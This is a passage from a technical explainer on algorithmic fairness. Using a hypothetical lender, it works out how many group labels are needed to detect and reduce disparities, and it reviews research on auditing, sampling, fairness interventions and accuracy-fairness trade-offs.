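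All these numbers hold only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose approved applicants in group B are twice as likely to answer as refused ones. The approval rate among those who answer would be 40%, and group B would seem better off than group A. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the lender more confident of the wrong result.

### Error rates need more labels than approval rates

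Every labelled applicant helps to measure an approval rate, but only those who would repay help to measure a true positive rate. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the variance by the share of people who count:

σ² = TPR × (1 − TPR) / P(Y = 1)

For the false positive rate, the divisor is the share who would default. The lender's figures from the first section give these numbers:

| Measure | Group A and group B | Labels at the best split | Labels in a random sample |
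|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30% and 25% | 2,490 | 6,620 |
| False positive rate | 15% and 10% | 6,140 | 13,500 |
| True positive rate | 33.8% and 30% | 6,250 | 17,400 |

The gaps in approval rates and false positive rates are both five points, but measuring the second takes more than twice as many labels because the false positive rate is calculated only from applicants who would default, and they make up a fifth to a quarter of the total. The true positive rate is calculated from most applicants, so the large number of labels it needs is due more to its smaller gap.

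Singh and colleagues worked through a similar example with US census data. Their model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and they compared white people with Black people. They needed 855 labels to detect a 9-point gap in the rate of favourable predictions and 1,379, about 1.6 times as many, to detect an 11-point gap in the true positive rate. If the gaps had been equal, the true positive rate would have needed more than twice as many labels. Tiny gaps take far more labels to detect: another measure differed by only 0.3 points between the groups, and detecting that would have taken 846,671 labels.

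The lender has no outcomes for refused applicants, so it cannot run the error-rate audits from its own records, but it can compare repayment rates among its borrowers. Detecting a difference between a repayment rate of 90% in group A and 85% in group B would take group labels for about 5,030 randomly chosen borrowers, or one in six.

### Small groups and intersections

A lender that also wants to compare applicants by sex and across three age bands has 12 groups instead of two. If sex and age are evenly spread, group B women in any one age band make up one applicant in 60. A random sample of 6,620 would include about 110 of them, enough to detect a gap of 11 points but not five. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 36,000 labels.

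Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With 12 independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The lender could lower the rate for each test to 5% divided by 12, or about 0.4%, but each test would then need about 75% more labels. Singh and colleagues leave open how an auditor could reduce the number of labels needed by sharing information between groups.

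Many published audits rely on small groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares favourable decisions only for groups with at least 100 test records, and error rates only for groups that also have at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Even so, its comparison of true positive rates by race in a diabetes dataset uses just 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If both rates were near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 23 percentage points. The readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, so the real margin is probably wider.

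The results of such audits can be unstable. *Same Model, Different People* reran models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a five-point limit. The gap changed sides in 6 of the 17 cases where sampling error alone made it unclear which side it was on, and in none of the other 43.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a related problem using synthetic medical records, for which they knew the true disparities. They point out that the precision of an estimated gap in true positive rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not on that group's total size. The number of diseases in which they found a significant disparity was only loosely related to the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could reveal. They warn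 that when an audit finds no disparity, the result alone doesn't show whether there is none or the subgroup was too small to reveal it.

A fixed limit on the measured gap ignores this problem, because it treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, change the test according to the amount of data. They count the approved and refused people inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a test based on the normal distribution, much like the one above. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian test:

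1. Start with a prior that treats every combination of the four proportions as equally likely.
2. Update it with the four counts, which gives a probability distribution over the true proportions.
3. Draw many sets of proportions from that distribution and calculate the gap in approval rates for each.
4. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps, and declare a disparity if zero lies outside it.

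This test gives usable uncertainty estimates for small groups, but it still needs enough people to detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup of 10 needs at least nine refusals before the test finds a disadvantage. If the model refuses 90%, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, and at that size all of them must be refused. The lender refuses about 70%, so by the same method a subgroup of 20 would need at least 19 refusals, and one with fewer than 10 members could never show a disadvantage. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls the range of sizes too small to show a disadvantage the "no-power zone".

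Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points on the COMPAS and US census data, using 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test records. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed limit was exceeded in about half of the splits, but their test found no significant disparity in any. Their test also detected a disparity for one large census group that the fixed limit missed. The flat prior is an assumption, and it matters most when there are few people. An auditor with reliable earlier results can use a prior based on those results instead.

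### Active auditing saves questions to the model

In active auditing, the auditor chooses each query to the model in light of the earlier answers. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied a regulator who can submit an applicant's details to a company's model and see only the decision. To estimate the gap in approval rates to within ε, random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². For linear models with d features, and groups whose features follow normal distributions, their method needs about

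min(d, 1/ε²)

queries, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. With 20 features and an error of two points, d is 20 and 1/ε² is 2,500. The regulator invents applicants, varies one feature at a time and repeatedly halves the interval in which the decision flips. This locates the model's boundary, from which the regulator can calculate the gap.

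The calculation works only if the regulator already knows the type of model and how the features are distributed in each group. The method therefore reduces the number of model queries needed, but not the number of group labels.

Yan and Zhang also consider a company that changes its model after the audit but keeps the answers it gave during the audit the same. In one of their examples, random sampling would let the company shift the gap by up to 50 points. They developed separate methods that prevent this, but these can require many more queries.

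Preventing every change would also block legitimate updates. In January 2026, Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, let the company tell the auditor which class of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap and finds a model in that class that preserves it. The number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to

SP / ε²

where SP, the statistical parity dimension, measures how many different patterns of treatment across the groups the models in the class can produce. SP is never larger than the usual measure of how hard a class of models is to learn, so the audit can be easier than reconstructing the model. But the dependence on ε is the same as for random sampling, and the bound offers no saving over it. The number of samples that Ajarra and Basu prove to be sufficient also grows as the groups become more unequal. It is 2.8 times as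 large for a 90:10 split like the lender's as for an even one.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) describes a method that could save more queries when there are several groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the company reveals only how its decisions about them differ. The auditor keeps a list of the patterns of differences that fit all the answers so far, and asks only about sets of people for which those patterns imply different answers. For k groups, direct sampling needs a number of queries proportional to k/ε². The number the new method needs grows no faster than 1/ε multiplied by a measure of the patterns' complexity, so the method helps most when the auditor wants a precise answer (a small ε). It assumes that the auditor knows which patterns are possible and has a pool of people already sorted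 by group.

In tests on COMPAS, German credit records and student records, it generally had a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than direct sampling or reconstructing the model, although reconstruction sometimes reached zero error. On COMPAS, its error was 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method, a difference with no practical importance.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) applied active auditing to language models in *Audit Me If You Can*. They measured how much better a model ranked cases in one group than in another, which requires outcomes as well as group labels. Their method trains two stand-in models that both fit the answers collected so far, one implying the largest possible gap and the other the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where the two disagree most. The table shows how many queries it took to bring the average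 error below each of two thresholds.

| Task | Allowed error | Active method | Random sampling within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Predicting occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Predicting occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row came from a model that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately given a severe disparity. The occupation figures come from a commercial model with a much smaller disparity of its own, where the saving was about fivefold at the tighter threshold and 1.4-fold at the looser one. All the texts already had outcomes and group labels.

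These methods may help an outside auditor who pays for each query or wants to reveal little about a company's model. The lender would gain almost nothing from them, since it can run its own model as often as it likes.

### Choosing whom to label

The lender can manage with fewer group labels by choosing which applicants to ask. It cannot oversample group B directly, but it knows everyone's district and decision. Labels from the South are more informative because 28% of applicants there belong to group B, compared with 4% in the North. Labels from approved applicants are also more informative because, in a random sample, one more group B member among the approved changes the estimate of that group's approval rate three times as much as one more among the refused.

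If the lender applies the Neyman allocation to the four combinations of district and decision, it needs about 3,970 labels instead of 6,620:

| Applicants | Number on file | Labels | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, approved | 5,500 | 720 | 13% |
| North, approved | 24,000 | 1,370 | 6% |
| South, refused | 19,500 | 880 | 5% |
| North, refused | 51,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

The lender then has to weight each answer by the number of applicants it represents. Otherwise approved applicants would count too heavily and both groups' approval rates would look too high. The lender also needs a rough estimate of group B's share in each district before it starts, perhaps from a pilot survey. Singh and colleagues warn that designing the main study around a pilot can bias the result, and suggest combining the estimates from the pilot and the main study to avoid this.

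When nobody knows which divisions of the population are useful, an algorithm can look for them. Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, estimate the average of an unknown label, which could be the share of approved applicants who belong to group B. Their algorithm first uses some labels to divide people into sets whose members are likely to have similar labels. It then spends part of the remaining budget evenly across the sets, and after that keeps choosing the set with the most remaining uncertainty for the labels already spent on it. With N labels, the squared error shrinks roughly as

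(ν + exp(−cN / log N)) / N

where ν is the error of the best available rule for guessing the label and c is a constant. For a simple random sample, it shrinks as the label's variance divided by N. The saving is therefore large when other information predicts the label well.

District predicts ethnicity too weakly for the basic version to help the lender. Even in the South, most applicants belong to group A, so the best guess for everyone is group A and the guesses give the algorithm no useful information. For this case, Morimoto and colleagues suggest penalising one kind of wrong guess more heavily, which could produce different guesses for the South and the North.

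*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) applies a similar idea to fairness. It trains a classifier to guess each person's group, then asks for the true group of the people the classifier is least certain about. To measure a gap in true positive rates, it asks only people with a positive outcome. This method needed far fewer group labels than choosing people at random. The lender could likewise ask only borrowers who repaid, but it would still have no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

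## How bias falls as more group labels are added

Detecting the lender's five-point gap takes group labels for about 6,600 randomly chosen applicants. Several experiments suggest that reducing a gap can take far fewer. In each, researchers varied the number of group labels a fairness intervention could use and measured the remaining disparity. In the best cases, a few hundred labels reduced the disparity nearly as much as a complete set, but in the worst, hiding a quarter of the labels removed about two-thirds of the benefit.

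### Early experiments on census data

*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first of these experiments, by four researchers at Google. They predicted which people in the US census data had high incomes, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Their neural network turns a person's features into an internal representation. One part predicts income from that representation, and another is trained to predict gender from it. Training adjusts the representation until the first part does well and the second does badly. Only the second part needs gender labels, so the first can be trained on every record, including those without gender labels.

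Without the second part, the network predicted a high income for men 19.1 percentage points more often than for women. The researchers then tried 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labelled people. In most cases, 500 labels (1.5% of the training data) had a marked effect on the disparities. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact figures.

Samples with equal numbers of men and women reduced the disparities much more than samples with the original mix, and their results varied less, but they also lowered accuracy more. As in an audit, building a balanced sample requires labelling more people than the sample includes. The lender would have to ask roughly 2,500 applicants which group they belong to in order to find 250 members of group B.

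Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, went down to 0.1% of the training data, which is only 20 to 30 people. Their method, BiFair, gives every training record a weight and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model briefly on all the weighted records, without using group labels.
2. Measure the disparity among the labelled people, and change the weights of all the records in the direction that reduces it.

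The researchers compared BiFair with reweighing, an older method that needs a group label for every training record. To fill in the missing labels, they trained a second model on the labelled people to guess everyone else's group. The table shows the average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, in percentage points. In the bank data, the task is to predict which customers will open a deposit account, and the groups are people above and below 25.

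| Training records with a label | BiFair, census | Reweighing, census | Reweighing, bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 7.8 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.25% | 6.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5% | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 5.8 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

On the census data, BiFair achieved 80% of its full reduction in bias with 0.1% of the labels, and using more than 0.25% made no clear difference. These figures are averages over ten runs, and the spread between runs was about eight times as large with 0.1% of the labels as with all of them. A lender that trains its model once could therefore get a much worse result than the average.

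On the bank data, reweighing left a smaller gap with 1% of the labels than with all of them. Ozdayi and colleagues suspect that a few wrong guesses about people's groups stop the model from fitting the training data too closely, but they did not test this.

In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) also used the labels to train a model that guesses people's groups, then applied a fairness constraint only to the people whose group it could guess with confidence. With labels for 20% of the census data, the gap in favourable predictions fell from 17.1 points to 0.7, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.0%. They repeated the experiment with labels for 15%, 10%, 5% and 3% of the data. Even at 3%, or about 1,465 people, the method kept its fairness and lost only a little accuracy.

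The census data made the task easy because the starting gap was large, the smaller group made up a third of the people, and the other columns predicted gender with 85% accuracy. In a more recent census dataset that Kenfack and colleagues examined, ordinary training produced a gap of 6 points instead of 18, and gender was predictable with only 68% accuracy. Measuring a gap a third as large with the same relative precision takes nine times as many labels.

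All three teams also had group labels for everyone in their test data, but did not count those labels towards the total. Beutel and colleagues tested on 8,140 people, and the other two teams on roughly 10,000 each. A lender that trained its model with 500 labels would still need thousands more to check whether the intervention had worked.

### Image data in 2026

Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues found a much stronger dependence on labels in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (May 2026). Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few artificial records, here ten images per class, so that later models can train on much less data. Ordinary distillation approximates the average image in each class, which mostly reflects the largest group. The paper's method calculates an average for each group and weights these averages equally, so it needs a group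 label for every image.

The researchers hid between 25% and 95% of the labels, then filled them in by clustering the images by appearance and giving each cluster the most common known label among its members. The table shows the largest gap in a model's accuracy between groups, in percentage points. For the digits and clothing, the groups are colours the researchers added. For the objects, they are colour and greyscale pictures. Only the faces are grouped by a real sensitive attribute.

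| Images | Ordinary distillation | 5% of labels | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| Clothing | 100 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| Objects and animals | 56.3 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 43.5 | 20.2 |
| Faces | 44.8 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 15.7 |

With 75% of the labels, the method kept over 90% of its benefit on the digit and clothing datasets but only about 35% on the two harder datasets. With 5% of the labels, it kept about half of its benefit on the digit dataset and a tenth on the face dataset.

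The sudden loss on the faces probably happened because the clusters did not match the groups, so many of the filled-in labels were wrong. The missing labels alone can hardly explain it, because a random three-quarters of the images would give almost the same group averages as the full set. In a separate test, Moslemi and colleagues deliberately gave 10% of the face images a wrong label, and the gap rose from 15.7 to 25.9 points. An organisation with labels for most of its records may therefore do better to ignore the unlabelled records than to fill in their labels badly.

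### Why the first labels help most

In Beutel's network and BiFair, the model learns to predict income from all the records. The group labels are used only for the correction, to determine which group is worse off, by how much, and which features or records to adjust. If the correction has few adjustable settings, group labels for a few people can be enough to estimate it.

Each additional label then helps less than the one before. Suppose the lender retrains its model with a single setting for the strength of the correction, and adjusts it until approval rates are equal among the labelled applicants. The rates will still differ among new applicants because the labelled ones were a random sample. If about 30% of each group gets a loan, the gap that remains is typically about as large as the standard error of an audit with the same number of labels:

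| Random labels used for the correction | Of these, in group B | Typical remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 4,000 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 8,000 | 800 | 1.7 points |
| 16,000 | 1,600 | 1.2 points |

Going from 1,000 labels to 4,000 shrinks the typical gap by 2.4 points. The next 12,000 labels shrink it by only another 1.2.

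With 500 labels, the lender would typically end up with a gap larger than its original five points, and the new gap might favour either group. It could limit the damage by applying only part of the correction. The same number of labels worked well for Beutel and colleagues because their gap was almost four times as large and their smaller group made up a third of the sample. A random sample of 500 people from the census data measures a 19-point gap with a typical error of about 3.5 points, whereas the lender would measure a five-point gap with a typical error of 6.5 points.

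As in an audit, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labelled people in that group. Ajarra and Basu therefore propose measuring sample size by the minimum number of people sampled from each group. A lender can learn little from a claim such as "1% of labels is enough" unless it knows how many members of the smaller group that 1% contained.

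The calculation overestimates how many labels some methods need. BiFair worked with perhaps eight labelled women, far fewer than the calculated number. One likely reason is that BiFair compares the size of the model's errors, which gives more information about each person than a yes-or-no decision. It also stops when the model's validation performance stops improving, whether or not the measured disparity has reached zero.

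### Why a model can be fair only to the people it was tested on

The more freedom a lender has to adjust its model, the more easily it can remove a gap among the labelled applicants without removing it among other applicants. Suppose it trains 20 models that all have a true gap of five points, and measures each gap on the same 500 labelled applicants. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one model showed a gap of less than one point. The errors are correlated because the applicants are the same, so the real chance is lower, but the smallest measured gap will still tend to understate that model's true gap.

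Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, give a limit on this effect. For two groups that make up shares p_A and p_B of the population, and n labelled people,

average difference between true and measured gap ≤ (1/p_A + 1/p_B) × √((κ + ln 2) / 2n)

κ measures how much information about the labelled records ends up in the model. If the lender ignores the records when it chooses a model, κ is zero. If it uses them to choose one of 20 finished models, κ is at most ln 20, or about 3, which makes the limit 2.3 times as high. If a model memorises its training records, κ can grow as fast as n, and extra labels then don't lower the limit.

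The first factor rises as the groups become more unequal in size, from 4 for two equal groups to 11 for a 90:10 split like the lender's and 101 for a 99:1 split.

The lender cannot use the formula as a practical guarantee. With 20,000 labels and 20 candidate models, it allows an average difference of 10.7 points, about ten times the ordinary sampling error. The formula is more useful for comparing plans, such as showing that testing fewer models has a similar effect to collecting more labels.

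Zamani and colleagues also distinguish between keeping people's groups private and measuring the gap reliably. A lender that limits how much its finished model reveals about people's groups can still get an unreliable gap from the training records, because the model can fit those records too closely through their other features.

Small groups remain hard to serve even when the data contain no noise. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that no training method can reliably find a rule with low disparity from a limited sample, even if a perfect rule exists for everybody. The sample contains too few people from the small group to show how the rule should treat them. This is a worst-case result that covers every possible population, including very unusual ones. A lender can do better if it correctly assumes, for instance, that income affects repayment in much the same way in both groups.

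Sampling error can also shift mistakes from one group to the other. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, most recently revised in October 2026, study a single linear model that serves two groups. The model's designer chooses how much each group's error should count:

minimise λ × error in group A + (1 − λ) × error in group B

With limited data, the designer gets a slightly different model from the one intended. The weighted total error may rise only a little while one group's error rises and the other's falls. A lender that chose to weight the groups equally could in effect be favouring one of them. The difference between the intended and actual errors shrinks at a rate set by the square roots of both groups' sample sizes, so a large sample from group A cannot make up for a small one from group B.

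### Labelling old records or gathering new ones

The lender could spend its money on asking past applicants for their ethnicity, or on gathering new records from group B. It already has repayment outcomes for 2,500 borrowers in group B but doesn't know which borrowers they are. Labelling everyone would identify them, so the lender could measure disparities and give those borrowers more weight, but it would still have only 2,500 examples of how people in group B repay. Only new loans, or outcomes from another source such as a credit bureau, would add to that number.

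Adding group labels to existing records is enough if the model has already learned the features it needs. That was the case for the bird photographs in the section on interventions, where a network recognised the birds but relied too heavily on the background. Collecting new records is more useful when the groups differ in ways that appear too rarely in the training data for the model to learn.

Moslemi and colleagues varied the mix of groups and how much the groups differed, using the pictures of objects and animals and training without distillation. The gap was 52.6 points when 85% of the images in each class came from one group, and 14.1 points when 60% did. They then fixed the share at 80% and made the groups look increasingly different, which raised the gap from 27.3 to 59.0 points. When the two groups' images were identical, there was no gap, however uneven the mix. A lender therefore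 gains most from new group B records if the signs of a good borrower differ between the groups.

The lender can check this once it has labelled its existing borrowers. It trains the model with a quarter, half and then all of the group B borrowers in its training data, and each time measures the error on group B borrowers outside that data. If the error is still falling at the last step, adding more group B borrowers should lower it further. If it has levelled off, the lender needs better features or a different intervention.

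New outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. As calculated earlier, lending to the 500 group B applicants who scored just below the cut-off would cost the lender as much as it earns on 50 good loans, and it would have to wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted. It would also need to know each applicant's ethnicity when deciding whether to lend. A lender that can't ask for ethnicity could instead approve a random tenth of all applicants in that score range, which would add about 50 borrowers from group B and 450 from group A.

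Group labels for refused applicants are also useful, even though those applicants have no recorded outcomes. Fallah and colleagues show that the best way to fit the model depends on whether the designer already knows how features such as income and debt are distributed in each group. A lender can learn these distributions from any labelled applicants, approved or refused. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from the borrowers in its sample, which adds a further error that grows with the difference between the groups.

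The best mix of new borrowers depends on whether the lender knows the distributions. If it does, it should collect more outcomes from the group that counts more in its objective and whose features and repayment vary more, which resembles the Neyman allocation for audits. If it doesn't and the groups differ strongly, it should collect outcomes from similar numbers of borrowers in each group. Neither choice determines how much weight the groups get in the model, so a lender can collect extra records from group B to estimate its model better and still count everyone's errors equally.

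### Letting each batch decide the next

The lender can't know in advance how quickly more data will reduce the error in each group. With adaptive sampling, it retrains the model after each batch of new records, estimates how fast each group's error is falling, and spends the next part of its budget where it expects the largest improvement for the money.

Suppose the part of each group's error that more data could remove is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's number of records, with the same constant for both groups. One extra record then reduces a group's error by an amount proportional to 1/n^1.5. With 27,000 borrowers in group A and 2,500 in group B, an extra record from group B would reduce B's error about 35 times as much as an extra record from group A would reduce A's.

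If the lender cared only about the average error, it would count group A nine times as heavily as group B. Adding a group B record would still reduce that error about four times as much as adding a group A record, so the lender should favour group B until it has about 6,200 borrowers from that group. If each new group B record cost more than four times as much as one from group A, it should start with group A instead.

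*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of how much data to collect from each group as an optimisation problem, with a fixed budget and a separate cost and learning rate for each group. In simulations of genetic risk scores with synthetic data, its adaptive method did better than sampling the groups equally or in proportion to their size.

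Adaptive sampling selects the training records, so their mix no longer matches the population. The lender therefore needs a separate random sample to measure the disparity.

### A stopping rule for the lender

The lender can also label its existing records in batches and stop when more labels no longer seem worthwhile. It should write down the rule for stopping before it sees any results. Otherwise it may keep going until a lucky measurement makes the gap look small, and stop there. A possible procedure is:

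1. Choose the measure, the largest acceptable gap, the largest acceptable loss of profit and the maximum number of labels. In this example, the lender measures the gap in approval rates, wants to show that it is below four points, and will label at most 36,000 people.
2. Label a random checking set of 20,000 past applicants, and never use it to train the model or choose its settings.
3. Label training records at random until there are 2,000, then 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Retrain the model at each step with the same method.
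4. After each step, measure the gap in the checking set and plot it, with its margin of error, against the number of labelled group B members in the training data.
5. Stop when the whole range of uncertainty is within four points of zero, when two doublings in a row each improve the gap by less than one point, or when the labels run out.

The number of training labels doubles each time because equal batches would soon make too little difference to see. The lender measures the gap up to five times, counting once before any correction. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, it allows 1% for each measurement and uses a margin of 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a checking set of 20,000, that is about 2.8 points. The results might look like this:

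| Training labels | Of these, in group B | Measured gap | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.4 points | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3.1 points | 0.3 to 5.9 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 2.0 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 1.1 points | −1.7 to 3.9 |

The lender would stop at 8,000 training labels, having labelled 28,000 people in total, most of them to check the result. A checking set of 6,620 people would be enough to detect the original gap 80% of the time, but the margin would be 4.8 points, so even a measured gap of zero would not satisfy the rule. Choosing whom to label by district and decision, as in the previous section, would reduce the number needed.

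It takes fewer labels to tell whether a change to the model has helped than to measure the gap itself. The lender can compare the old and new decisions for the same people, most of whom get the same decision from both models. If the lender moved to equal approval rates in the North and South, it could use the checking set to measure the change in the gap with a typical error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 for the gap itself.

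The margins in the table are valid only if the lender uses the checking set solely to decide when to stop. If the lender switches methods after a disappointing result, information from the checking set has entered the model. Zamani and colleagues show that this information accumulates over successive steps, and that a decision to stop adds to it if the decision depends on a fresh look at the data. A lender that wants to experiment freely should set aside another set of labelled applicants and use it once, to test the final model.

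If doubling the number of group labels twice has barely narrowed the gap and it is still too large, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to reduce it enough. The method may be unable to close the gap without knowing people's ethnicity at decision time, or the model may have seen too few borrowers from group B.

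## Comparing interventions by the group data they need

The lender could leave its model alone, use group-labelled validation data to choose or correct a model, use group-labelled training data to retrain it, or ask every new applicant for their ethnicity. Suppose it wants predictive parity and tests one intervention of each kind. A model's calibration error is the difference between the repayment rates implied by its scores and the actual rates. The table shows this error for the group where it is highest.

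| Intervention | Group labels needed | Worst-group calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| A: Train for accuracy only | None | 4.0% |
| B: Correct the scores | Validation data | 3.0% |
| C: Penalise miscalibration in training | Training and validation data | 3.4% |
| D: Use ethnicity as an input | All stages | 2.0% |

The lender can rule out C, because B leaves less error and needs fewer labels. It cannot rule out A, B or D this way, because moving from A to B or from B to D reduces the error but takes more group data. Economists call such options Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Together they form a Pareto frontier.

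This one is a data-bias frontier, with the group data requirement on one axis and the remaining bias on the other. It contains every intervention for which no tested alternative gives less bias without using more group data. The frontier can therefore change as more interventions are tested. If the lender found a method that needed no labels and left an error of 2.5%, A and B would both drop off.

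### The accuracy-fairness frontier

Researchers more often plot accuracy against disparity. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, did this for about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets. On each of the main datasets, they combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods and tried 50 random settings of each combination. They then took the most accurate model and gave each racial group its own cut-off. This correction matched or beat all the other methods at every level of equalised odds.

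Earlier comparisons often made cut-offs look worse than they were. Some compared cut-offs that equalised error rates exactly with methods that equalised them only roughly, and some started from models of different quality. To remove the differences in model quality, Cruz and Hardt reset the cut-offs of every fairness-trained model to maximise accuracy alone, so that they could see how good its underlying scores were.

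Using separate cut-offs for each group requires knowing every new person's group, and an accuracy-fairness chart does not show that requirement. A group-blind method that does slightly worse on such a chart can still be on the data-bias frontier.

### Removable and irremovable disparity

Some disparity comes from a poor choice of model or training method, and some from the data themselves. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separate the two by asking how accurate any model could be within a fairness limit α:

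best accuracy = max over all models of P(D = Y), subject to disparity ≤ α

Suppose the best possible model is correct for 86% of people without a fairness constraint and 84% with one, and an organisation's own fair model is correct for 81%. Better methods could recover the three points between 81% and 84%, which Wang and colleagues call epistemic discrimination. The two points between 84% and 86% reflect aleatoric discrimination, which no method can remove while the data stay the same.

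Nobody can test every possible model, so Wang and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the best achievable accuracy. The accuracy of any existing intervention is a lower bound. On the older US census data and COMPAS, the best existing interventions came close to the upper bound, which leaves little room for new methods to improve. However, the researchers removed sampling error by training and testing models on the same complete datasets. A lender with 2,500 borrowers in group B would have sampling error and could fall well short of the upper bound.

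The limit also depends on what an organisation knows about people. Wang and colleagues erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the feature values for women in the census data and for Black defendants in COMPAS, but only 10% for men and white defendants. As more values went missing, the accuracy of an actual intervention fell. The best achievable accuracy also fell, and more complete records would have raised it, which a better algorithm could not do.

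Using a group label can also raise the highest accuracy a model can reach. In Hou and Zhang's simulation, the best possible rule was much more accurate when it could use the label. A model that uses the label may therefore be able to remove disparity that a group-blind model cannot.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that a lender can use to estimate its own limit. The method needs only a group label and an estimated chance of repayment for each person. It uses one part of the data to set a cut-off for each group and the other to measure the resulting error and disparity. The estimate covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, for models that take the group as an input. For the same strength of correction, the guarantee for demographic parity can require 625 times as many records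 for a group that makes up 10% of people as for one that makes up half.

### The LinkedIn and Columbia benchmark

Hsu and colleagues propose four criteria for choosing an intervention: the group data it requires, the engineering effort it takes, how much it reduces the disparity, and how it affects the model's performance. They measured all of these except engineering effort, which differs too much between companies. They also built data-bias frontiers from nearly 400 variations of more than 20 methods.

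Hsu and colleagues used ten datasets and ran three trials per dataset, each with a new random 60/20/20 split. Six of the datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and cover 12 western states. Their tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance. The other four, which are older and smaller, are the US census data used in earlier sections, COMPAS, German credit records and a bank's marketing records.

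They measured predictive parity by worst-group calibration error. To calculate a group's error, they sorted its members by score and found the range of scores where predicted and actual outcomes differed most in total. They then divided that difference by the size of the group. Suppose the lender's test data contain 500 borrowers from group B. Among the 200 who score between 75 and 85, the model predicts that 180 will repay, but only 170 do. If no other range has a larger difference, the calibration error is 10/500, or 2%.

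The fairness penalty that Hsu and colleagues developed, which targets the largest calibration error in any group, applies the idea of group DRO to calibration. They call the method group-robust calibration training. For neural networks, the calibration loss in a group of m people is based on

(1/m²) × sum over all pairs i, j of (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j)

Here r_i is the model's confidence in its prediction for person i, c_i is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if not, and k is larger the closer the two confidence values are. If the model is overconfident about two people with similar confidence values, the product of the two errors is positive and raises the loss. If it is overconfident about one and underconfident about the other, the product is negative and the errors partly cancel. The loss therefore penalises consistent miscalibration more than random error.

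Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, needed a rougher version that uses the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and gives more weight to records from groups with a high loss. The group-robust calibrator in the tables below makes a small correction to the scores and needs group labels only for the validation data.

For each dataset, Hsu and colleagues found the best method at each level of group data. They counted a level as Pareto-optimal if its best method had a lower error than every method that used less group data. The results for boosted trees were:

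| Group labels needed | Methods tested | Datasets where optimal | Method most often best |
|---|---|---|---|
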